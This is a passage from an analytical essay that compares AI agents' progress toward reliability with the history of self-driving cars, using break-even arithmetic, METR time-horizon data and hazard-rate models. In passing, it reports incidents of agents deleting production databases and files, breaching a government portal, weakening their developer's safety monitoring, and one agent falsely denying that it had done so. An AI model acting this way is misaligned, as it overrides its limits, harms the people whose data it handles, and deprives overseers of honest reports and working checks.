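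These errors are small compared with those in self-driving forecasts. In April 2019, Musk promised a million self-driving Teslas by the end of 2020, at most 20 months away. Tesla's first rides without a monitor came after 81 months, about four times as long, and in only a handful of cars.

Todd's results don't refute the argument from driving, because most of them, such as mathematics scores, measure ability under test conditions, whereas Christiano bet on a service that the public could use. A car that drove perfectly around Palo Alto in 2014 would also have beaten many forecasts of what cars could do by then. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little change in employment or economic output by now.

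Revenue is harder for sceptics to dismiss because it shows that customers find the models useful. OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in revenue at about 67 times the recent rate of the Alphabet division that includes Waymo. But much of that revenue comes from AI that people supervise, so it is more like Tesla's sales of driver assistance than Waymo's fares.

Todd's misses are also not independent. Forecasters in early 2025 did not know whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last, and many guessed that it would partly slow down. It didn't, so nearly all their forecasts were too low. If progress does slow down, nearly all of the next forecasts could be too high.

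### Karpathy changes his mind about coding agents

Karpathy began using agents for most of his own coding about two months after he forecast a "decade of agents". In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and in December those shares swapped, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He called it the biggest change to how he works in roughly two decades of programming. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

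Karpathy gave the example of a dashboard for analysing video. He described it in plain English, and an agent built it in 30 minutes, solving problems along the way. He said it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* that by March he had not written a line of code in months. In the spring he said he couldn't remember when he had last corrected the agent, according to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*.

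This is a retreat from Karpathy's verdict of October 2025 that agents "just don't work". It shows that a person who knows the driving precedent better than almost anyone can still misjudge how soon AI will become useful. It is weaker evidence against the march of nines, because in January he was still telling people to watch agents "like a hawk" on code that mattered, much as a driver supervises a self-driving car. He said the agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. The agent he had described to Patel was also something like an employee, who does far more than write code.

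Karpathy joined Anthropic, which sells a leading coding agent, in May 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). He made his statements about December before joining, so the job can't explain them, but he now has an interest in the outcome.

### Choosing a precedent

An advocate can get almost any forecast by choosing the right example. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the share of promising technologies that take decades to spread is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If they examine n technologies and find that s were slow, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will be slow.

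| Cases examined | Chance that the next technology is slow |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Self-driving cars | 67% |
| Cars, electric motors and personal computers | 80% |
| Those three and three fast ones | 50% |

One slow case changes the estimate by only 17 points, and three cases chosen because they were slow shouldn't change it at all. Fast cases are easy to find. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that language models made translation software almost trivial to build.

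AI has spread either very fast or hardly at all, depending on whether one counts users or serious use. A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But most people used generative AI rarely, so it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. In October 2026 Karpathy estimated that about 20 million people, or one in 400 worldwide, were using the best models for complex projects.

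*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes the "normal technology" view for inferring from gradual impacts that AI is like past technologies, since a very different technology might also start slowly.

Driving is therefore a useful precedent only where the causes that slowed it are also present. If self-driving cars were slow to arrive because developers couldn't let them learn from dangerous mistakes, the precedent applies to agents whose mistakes are dangerous and hard to simulate, but not to agents writing programs they can test and fix repeatedly before anyone uses them. Christiano objected in 2023 that there were no grounds for expecting the need for reliability to hold back software engineering as much as driving, because engineers can test their work and drivers can't. He also doubted Brooks's assumption that driving is the easier job, since evolution has made people exceptionally good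 at seeing and reacting quickly. If he is right about that, AI could do much of an engineer's work before it can drive everywhere.

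## Which features of driving do software and office work share?

How many nines an AI agent needs before it can work without a human depends mainly on what its failures cost. Suppose that removing the human from a task saves s dollars each time, and that each failure costs L dollars on average. If the agent fails on a share p of tasks, full automation pays when p × L is less than s. The break-even rule is therefore:

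p < s / L

In an invented example, a robotaxi ride saves $10 and costs $5 million when it fails, so it breaks even at 2 failures per million rides, or 5.7 nines. A draft letter saves $5 and costs $20 when it is wrong, so it breaks even at 1 failure in 4, or 0.6 nines. On Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work, reaching break-even would take more than nine times as much work for the ride as for the letter.

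A task needs log₁₀(L/s) nines of reliability, so a safeguard that cuts L, the loss per failure, to a tenth means the task needs one fewer nine.

The person being replaced also makes mistakes. If humans fail at a rate h, the condition becomes p < h + s/L. Human drivers have about 2.1 crashes with a serious injury or death per million ten-mile trips, and including them would roughly double the number of failures the robotaxi company is allowed. Regulators and passengers are unlikely to accept this condition, because it allows a car to be more dangerous than a human driver as long as it is cheaper.

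The rule also assumes that the company pays for the damage and can survive it. A company that would go bankrupt from a single $5 million loss needs a larger margin. A company whose customers bear the loss may automate too early.

### The cost of an error

Driving needed so many nines mainly because crashes do so much harm. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator wrote that the worst a language model may do is talk nonsense, whereas a self-driving car can kill. That contrast was fair for chatbots, because a person reads the output and decides what to do with it, but an agent can act on its own faulty output. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and its count can't be turned into a failure rate without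 the number of tasks that agents completed safely.

Karpathy told Patel that failures in production software, like failures in driving, can do great harm, and that in software "it's almost unbounded how terrible something could be". The break-even rule uses the average loss from a mistake, which also depends on how often a mistake becomes a disaster, so a terrible worst case doesn't by itself mean that no failure rate is low enough.

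Suppose an agent's code change saves $500 and a bad change usually costs $1,000 to repair, but some bad changes cost $100 million.

| Share of bad changes that become disasters | Average loss per bad change | Bad changes the company can afford |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $11,000 | 1 in 22 |
| 1 in 100 | About $1 million | 1 in 2,000 |

Karpathy is therefore right about code that protects millions of people's personal data, where many mistakes could be disastrous, but almost no mistake in a program that makes charts for one office could be disastrous.

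Patel also argued that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to match human drivers, who by his figures make a mistake about once every seven years. But agents write code so fast that they would do seven years' worth of work in far less time. If a programmer breaks an important system once every seven years, agents doing the work of 2,500 programmers at the same standard would break one almost every day. The break-even rate doesn't change, because the savings grow with the number of tasks. The public would still notice the daily failures, as it notices blocked ambulances when a robotaxi fleet grows.

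### Can the mistake be undone?

Office software often lets people undo a mistake or restore a saved version, which is impossible after a car crash. But agents can still do many things that are hard to reverse. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by reversibility. They judged that 333 change nothing, mostly because they only read information, and put 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class. These are draft judgements. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI model, 67 moved to a less reversible class and six to a more reversible one. The count also doesn't show how often agents use each tool.

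Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: somebody has a full record of that state, the person or agent responsible for the change can undo it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the last condition as soon as the customer reads it. Even a private file can be hard to restore. In their experiments, restoring a saved copy erased work that somebody else had added since.

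Undoing a command may also leave its consequences in place. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, reverting a local file does not retract a published release. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that the ability to reverse past decisions was the rarest of the capabilities it examined, and that the ability to reverse outside effects, such as payments, was even rarer.

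### Changes to live systems

Making unsupervised changes to a system that customers are using closely resembles driving. The changes take effect at once and can be impossible to reverse. They may also fail because of an unusual combination of settings that the test copy of the system lacks.

In April 2026, an agent took nine seconds to erase three months of customer data at PocketOS, a software company (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data, according to SecurityLab (2026). An agent with access to a production server wiped months of editing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

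Suppose such a change saves $50 of an engineer's time and a bad one destroys data worth $500,000. The company breaks even at 1 bad change in 10,000, so the agent needs four nines of reliability. If a complete backup cuts the loss to $5,000, the agent needs only two. The company can also limit which systems the agent may alter, much as a robotaxi company limits where its cars may go. Both measures cost much less than two more nines, but the Claude Opus 5 case shows that a backup can replace those nines only if it works.

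### Can the work be checked first?

A robotaxi's software can check a planned path a moment before following it, but nobody can test the whole ride in advance. An AI agent can write a program, test it and start again before anyone uses the result.

Suppose an agent gets a programming task right half the time, and a checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. The chance that n attempts produce no correct answer is (1/2)ⁿ, so ten attempts give three nines of reliability and each further nine takes about 3.3 more. Karpathy's rule holds exactly here, but each nine takes only a few more runs, whereas at Tesla it took his team years. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but an agent that has misunderstood the task may fail the same way every time.

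An imperfect checker limits how much retrying can help. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 1% of accepted answers will be wrong however many attempts the agent makes, so the agent can't get beyond two nines. Reliability then depends more on the checker than on the agent. Ordinary software tests are imperfect checkers because they try only some of the possible inputs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover them all.

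### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification, mathematically proving that a program has some property, used to take experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude wrote such proofs for 123 widely used open-source libraries.

They began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. By the rule of three, a billion clean runs rule out only failure rates above 3 in a billion. A library with a lower failure rate can still be vulnerable, because an attacker can search for an input that triggers a failure. The proofs covered inputs of up to 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

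EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how 239 of these tests were turned into proofs. Each test was restated as a property of the compiled program: for every input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof of each property, and the core of Rocq, a proof-checking program, verified it. The work took a few weeks.

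The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

No person could read 180 million lines of proof, but nobody has to, because a computer can check them. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Agents can therefore work for days with little supervision. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, in 13 million lines. Mathematicians who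 began working on such a proof in 2024 expected it to take several years.

Writing software with machine-checked proofs differs from driving about as much as any skilled work does. A robotaxi company has to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars are safe, and each software update weakens that evidence. A new version of a program needs a new proof, but an AI agent can write the proof and a proof checker can test it before the release.

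However, the libraries' proofs show that the tested parts of a library don't crash, not that they return the right answer. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of Linux and the processor. Anthropic failed to prove some other programs safe, though it published specifications for them.

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should say which properties of a piece of software have been proved instead of calling it "formally verified". Readers of a proof still have to trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker. In an example from jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the proved code but exposed two bugs in parts the proofs did not cover.

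As proofs get easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in specifying what the program should do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) calls this the new bottleneck. Their employer sells verification services, but other projects support their claim. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026), agents built proofs about software that unpacks compressed files, but humans kept control of the specifications. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* proposes reducing the work of writing specifications by having a person write one generator that produces them for a whole class of tasks. The approach suits jobs such as translating code between languages, where the original code defines the correct result.

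Most office work has no such original to compare with. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) addresses the same problem in software. A logic bug breaks an unwritten rule about how a program should behave, and it rarely causes a failure that automated tools can detect. A payroll program that pays everybody twice may run without an error. Likewise, a grammar checker will pass a well-written letter that quotes a client the wrong price.

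### Is partial automation worth anything?

Robotaxi companies earn little until they can remove the driver, whereas Tesla could sell driver assistance years earlier. Automating software and office work is more like Tesla's business, because companies can sell AI tools that still need a person to supervise them.

Suppose a person can review a draft letter for $1. The reviewer catches nine in ten of the bad drafts, and somebody then has to write those letters by hand.

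| Share of drafts that are bad | Gain per draft if nobody reviews it | Gain per draft with review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$7.00 | $0.10 |
| 20% | $1.00 | $2.70 |
| 10% | $3.00 | $3.35 |
| 5% | $4.00 | $3.68 |

With review, the agent is worth using even if it gets most draft letters wrong. Review is no longer worth doing once fewer than about 1 in 14 drafts is bad.

The blogger thezvi similarly argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that models that only answer questions and help find bugs can still make programmers much more productive, though far less so than models that successfully write large blocks of code. AI companies can therefore sell models that have reached only the early nines and use the money to work on the later nines.

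An agent's early usefulness is a poor guide to when it can work without a human, though. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary recorded agent runs under a policy that required agents to ask permission before any action that was hard to undo. The agents would have asked about 1.6 times per run, and only 119 runs would have succeeded without a request.

### Response time, fleet and feedback

Patel suggested that driving was also harder because a car has to respond immediately. At 30 mph it travels 44 feet in a second, so its software can't spend a minute processing an unusual situation. He guessed that this forced developers to use small models. An office agent can use a much larger model, check its own work or wait for a person to answer a question. Karpathy roughly agreed but expected some limits on response time once companies have to supply computing power for huge amounts of office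 work.

Agents often act quickly, though they don't need to, which makes them hard to supervise. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a person who took ten seconds to notice and stop it would have lost more than 4,600 files. The driver of a supervised car can often prevent a crash by braking, but an agent's supervisor may have to approve risky actions in advance.

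Patel's strongest objection was that serving another customer with an AI model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", and he therefore expects industry to adopt AI much faster. Waymo had a supplier for 62,000 minivans before its software could use them, so the need for cars did little to delay the first driverless services. It did slow their later expansion, a delay that agents should largely avoid. But every copy of a model has the same faults, and one bad update can affect millions of users at once.

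Feedback on code is also much faster. A robotaxi fleet can take months to encounter a rare situation again, whereas a programmer's tests may take seconds. But feedback is this fast only when a computer can check the result. Second Thoughts cites a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Anyone training an agent to hire staff or draft contracts might wait years to learn whether its decisions were good.

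### How much do language models get free?

Self-driving car developers spent many of their early years on basic perception and on getting software to handle slightly unfamiliar scenes. Patel argued that today's AI models already have these abilities and some common sense. He compared using them in a new field to taking a current self-driving car to a new city, which he said would be hard but wouldn't take ten years.

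Karpathy doubted how much language models provide without extra work, because they are still fallible and have many gaps. He thought software engineering was in some ways much harder than driving, since driving is only one of the thousands of things people do and software has "more surface area". But he gave Patel's argument some support when he agreed that language models are more general and said that a specialised system may be harder to build because it does not emerge from more general training.

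Patel's comparison fits Waymo's record quite well, since Waymo took far less time to open service in later cities than in Phoenix. However, Waymo had already shown that the software it took to those cities worked without a driver elsewhere. Agents would be in the same position only after doing one demanding job unsupervised to a similar standard.

General knowledge may also help more with the early nines than with the late ones. If a language model starts with two nines, then by Karpathy's rule three-fifths of the work remains for a job that needs five nines, and none for a job that needs only two. Waymo's cars still drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, after the company had begun using Gemini's general knowledge in its driving software.

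Karpathy's point about surface area applies mainly to an agent that could replace a whole employee. A company can start with one kind of invoice or bug, much as Waymo started with one suburb, so the agent faces far fewer kinds of rare cases.

### Liability and resistance

Karpathy also expects agents to face their own legal, insurance and social problems. He asked what the equivalent of people putting a traffic cone on a Waymo would be. Such resistance caused little of the early delay in self-driving cars, but drivers' unions have since helped keep robotaxis out of several states. Office workers could organise in the same way.

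Responsibility can be harder to assign for an agent's mistake than for a robotaxi's, because one company usually runs the whole robotaxi service. After PocketOS lost its data, its founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the Claude model it used, among others. Baba Aissa reported that many people online blamed Crane. If customers have to pay for such losses, they will be slower to give agents access to live systems, while AI developers who have to pay will limit what their agents may do. Either way, whoever expects to pay will apply the break-even rule to the full loss.

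### The verdict on each feature

| Feature of driving | Did it make driving slow? | Do software and office work share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are very costly | Yes, it set the number of nines needed | Only some tasks, such as changing live systems or handling private data |
| Mistakes can't be undone | Yes | Partly: drafts and saved files are easy to restore, but messages, payments and deleted data often aren't |
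| Nobody can check the work before it takes effect | Yes | No for code with good tests or proofs; yes for much work that depends on judgement |
| Partial automation earns little | Yes for robotaxis, no for driver assistance | No |
| The system must respond at once | Yes, though it was probably not the main cause | Rarely |
| Growth needs a physical fleet | It slowed expansion, not the first services | No, although agents need computing power |
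| Feedback is slow | Yes | No for most code; yes where results take months or years to appear |
| The task is broad, with many rare cases | Yes | Yes for a general-purpose employee, much less for a narrow job |
| Liability and public resistance | Only a little at first, but more in some states since 2025 | Yes, and responsibility is less clear |

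## How AI agents' reliability compares with the driving record

On standard tests, AI agents are gaining nines about as fast as Karpathy's team did at Tesla, and possibly faster. But they have not yet reached the first nine (90% reliability) on much real work. No AI developer appears to publish how often its agents do harm when unsupervised.

### Measuring agents by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Task length is the time a human expert would need, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time.

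METR tests models on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The best model METR had measured by March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes (METR, 2026). The best 80% horizon reached three hours in April, according to Todd. In November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

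The horizon has also been doubling faster. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days since 2019 and 130.8 days since 2023. The November figure was about 3.6 months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, forecast in January that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that forecast was much too low.

The longest time horizons are very uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the few tasks that METR has made public cuts the model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in METR's January set, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks over eight hours.

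### From time horizons to nines

We can infer little from a 50% horizon alone about the short tasks an agent could do with two or three nines. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested a simple way to estimate their length from the 50% horizon, which is to treat an agent as having the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. That would make sense if a task is a long series of steps and a mistake at any of them ends the attempt.

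Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next minute the hazard. If it is constant, success falls with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), and the longest task an agent can complete with probability p is:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

For p = 99%, log₂(1/p) is 0.0145, so an agent that succeeds half the time on 10-hour tasks succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 8.7 minutes. Each additional nine of reliability cuts that length to about a tenth.

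In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success is 2^(−(t/h)^k). This is the constant-hazard model when k = 1, but if k is below 1, the hazard rate declines as the task goes on. Every AI model in the data had a k below 1, and most were close to 0.6.

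| Success rate | Longest task with a constant hazard | Longest task with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | Less than 1 second |

Compared with a constant hazard, a declining hazard raises success rates on long tasks but lowers them on short ones, where users might hope for several nines. On a 40-hour task, the same agent would succeed 20% of the time with a declining hazard and 6% with a constant one.

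Opus 4.6 fits the second column better than the first. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would be almost four hours, but it is only 1 hour 10 minutes. METR found that much of the difference comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks. When it counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled. These failures distort the curve in a study of average ability, but they are the most important data for measuring reliability in nines.

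In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. If half an hour of work is split into short pieces, AI may therefore be hardly more reliable on each piece than on the whole.

Nobody knows the true 99% horizon. METR doesn't report one, because that would require many more very short tasks. By the rule of three, showing 99% reliability takes about 300 independent tasks without a failure, which is more than METR has in total. Gus Hamilton, whose analysis had changed Ord's mind, compared the curve above with METR's own and found that they fit about equally well, even though the 99% horizon from one was a twentieth of that from the other. Ord called these horizons "deeply uncertain" and noted that much useful work requires such high reliability.

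### How fast are agents gaining nines?

If the hazard is constant, an agent whose half-life grows tenfold fails a tenth as often on any given short task, so it gains one nine of reliability. If k = 0.6, the same growth adds only 0.6 nines, and gaining a full nine requires a half-life about 46 times as long.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Time per nine with a constant hazard | Time per nine with k = 0.6 |
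|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 12 months | 20 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 14 months | 24 months |
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 21 months | 3 years |

Tesla took 20 to 30 months to add each nine of reliability, going by Karpathy's recollection. Waymo took more than five years per nine even in its good period, going by its disengagement score, which is a poor measure. Agents are therefore probably adding nines on METR's tasks at Tesla's pace or somewhat faster.

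These estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape as models improve. Some evidence supports this. Ord reports little change in k between older and newer models, and METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But a steady pace doesn't confirm Karpathy's rule, because AI companies have greatly increased their spending over these years, and later nines may have cost much more than earlier ones.

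### Do agents fail on the same tasks every time?

An agent that succeeds half the time may fail at random, or it may fail every time on the same half of the tasks. In METR's runs on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Retrying helps only on the third of tasks where the agent's results are inconsistent. If the agent succeeds half the time on those tasks and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, ten attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to 67%. More attempts would not bring it to one nine (90%), because it fails another third of the tasks every time. If all its failures were random, ten attempts would give 99.9%.

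This mixture could also explain why the hazard declines. If an agent fails early on the tasks it can't do, most of the attempts still running after an hour are on tasks it can finish.

New models often improve on earlier ones by suddenly succeeding at whole tasks. METR listed six public tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 did not always succeed, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
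|---|---|---|
| Work out which option does worse | 0% | 0% |
| Find a formula that fits data | 0% | 83% |
| Train a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Get a language model to solve programming contest problems | 25% | 100% |
| Work out a small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

The list favors Opus 4.6 because it leaves out tasks on which Opus 4.6 could at best have matched the older model. A score of 100% here is also far from proof of reliability, because METR typically runs each task eight times, and eight successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 31%.

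Driving failures are also a mixture of this kind. Waymo's August 2025 software made the same mistake around school buses across the fleet, and because it kept happening, engineers could look for the cause. A failure that an agent repeats every time is likewise easier to find and fix than one that appears once in a thousand runs.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

Agents do much worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that software can mark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how the company's staff use agents, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives the main results. The agents' success rates were all below one nine, or 90%. They completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help and 79% of checks on training runs, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the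 software that runs finished models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with extrapolations of METR's chart. Naam estimated that the real 80% horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolations were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times longer.

Some of that gap may come from the comparison itself. Naam had to estimate METR horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, and staff may give agents some impossible tasks. Naam considers both objections and still thinks the extrapolations are badly misleading. According to Faisal, OpenAI agrees at least that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

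OpenAI's numbers are also evidence against a constant hazard. If the hazard were constant, an agent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would have a half-life of 50 minutes and complete a three-hour task only 8% of the time. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of about that length. If the two figures describe similar work, k is about 0.5, close to the value from METR's tests.

Tasks that require judgement are harder still for AI agents. METR asked models to design tests for its own research, and its staff found none of the tests good enough, though the best model came close. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

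*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also found that parts of the company's AI research were becoming automated while people remained involved.

This resembles supervised driving, but the supervisors do much more. Waymo's test drivers in California took over about once per 19,000 miles in 2025, or once in 1,900 ten-mile trips, while Google's engineers contributed to 88% of changes. Some of this work wasn't correcting the agent's mistakes, though. An engineer who tells an agent what a change should do is like a robotaxi passenger who gives a destination. The 88% therefore can't be converted into a failure rate, and neither can a count of disengagements.

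### Incidents without a denominator

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. In one, an agent breached an Australian government portal for health insurance data. In two later cases, reported in ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so.

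Like crash reports without mileage, these cases don't give a failure rate. If OpenAI's agents had carried out a million tasks over the period, 19 bad ones would mean 4.7 nines, and if they had carried out a billion, 7.7. The count of 19 is also a minimum, because it includes only cases that OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. Insurers' researchers lacked mileage for every robotaxi company except Waymo, which publishes its miles.

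OpenAI has published one figure for misbehaviour as a share of cases, but it comes from a test. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond what they were allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

That is a large improvement on one kind of failure. OpenAI built the test after a real incident, much as Waymo builds simulations from events on the road. The number of nines the result supports depends on the number of runs. Even if there were no failures in 100 runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Waymo had simulated floods before one of its cars drove into one, so a good test result may not hold in use.

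Driving data also show that failures can be far more common than harmful failures. Waymo's cars in California stop for remote assistance once per 204 miles, or about every 14 hours at 15 mph. If those stops come at random, a car has a 50% chance of driving for about nine and a half hours without one, which is not far from Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours. But the cars collide with something only once in about 11,000 hours, because they usually detect the problem and stop safely.

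An hour of driving is very different from an hour of programming, so the two figures are similar partly by coincidence. The similarity still suggests that an agent with a modest success rate could work alone if it fails safely. METR's tests don't measure whether agents fail safely, because they score each attempt only as pass or fail. An agent that stops to say it can't do the task gets the same score as one that deletes the database.

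### Removing the doctor in stages

Utah's schedule for removing the human supervisor of an AI prescriber resembles the removal of safety drivers from self-driving cars. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the rules.

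| Patients | What the doctor does | Nearest equivalent in driving |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it is issued | Safety driver at the wheel |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | Driverless car, with staff studying every trip |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Driverless service with routine monitoring |

The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The list defines its operating domain, which is an easy one to start with, as suburban Phoenix was for self-driving cars. A wrong acne cream rarely does lasting harm, so the system needs few nines of reliability under the break-even rule.

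It could not show many nines this way. By the rule of three, 100 correct prescriptions rule out only error rates above 3%, and 500 rule out rates above 0.6%, which is 2.2 nines. According to Becker's, the stages depend on the number of patients. The 250,000 test miles that Washington, D.C., considered requiring of robotaxis have the same weakness. After the 500th patient, the chance of finding rare errors depends largely on how many cases doctors check. If a doctor checked 20 cases a week, an error that occurred once in 1,000 prescriptions would turn up about once a year.

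Errors are easier to measure in the pilot than in test driving. A safety driver takes over only after noticing something wrong, and then nobody can be sure what the car would have done next. In the pilot, the AI makes a complete decision, and a doctor judges each of the first 500. Those judgements would give a real error rate for a defined task if Utah or the company published them.

### The missing figure

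The best counterpart to Waymo's crash rate would be the number of harmful failures per task when agents work unsupervised. Harm would have to mean events that outsiders can check, such as data lost without a backup, money sent to the wrong account or private records exposed, just as they can check whether an airbag opened. The developer would also have to report how many tasks of each kind its agents had carried out and which version of the model did them. The comparison would also need a failure rate for people doing the same jobs, since they make such mistakes too.

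METR publishes success rates on tests, and OpenAI and Google publish some from their own internal use. OpenAI also publishes a list of incidents. Naam complains that Anthropic releases less detail about its internal use than OpenAI does, and that it had METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on how much Anthropic's models speed up its research.

Agents could produce the missing evidence far faster than cars did. Showing that harmful failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 tasks without one, and a service that handled a million tasks a day would complete that many in 43 minutes. Checking whether any of those tasks caused harm would be the slow part. A robotaxi collision is usually obvious within seconds, but a wrong figure in a contract may go unnoticed until somebody relies on it.
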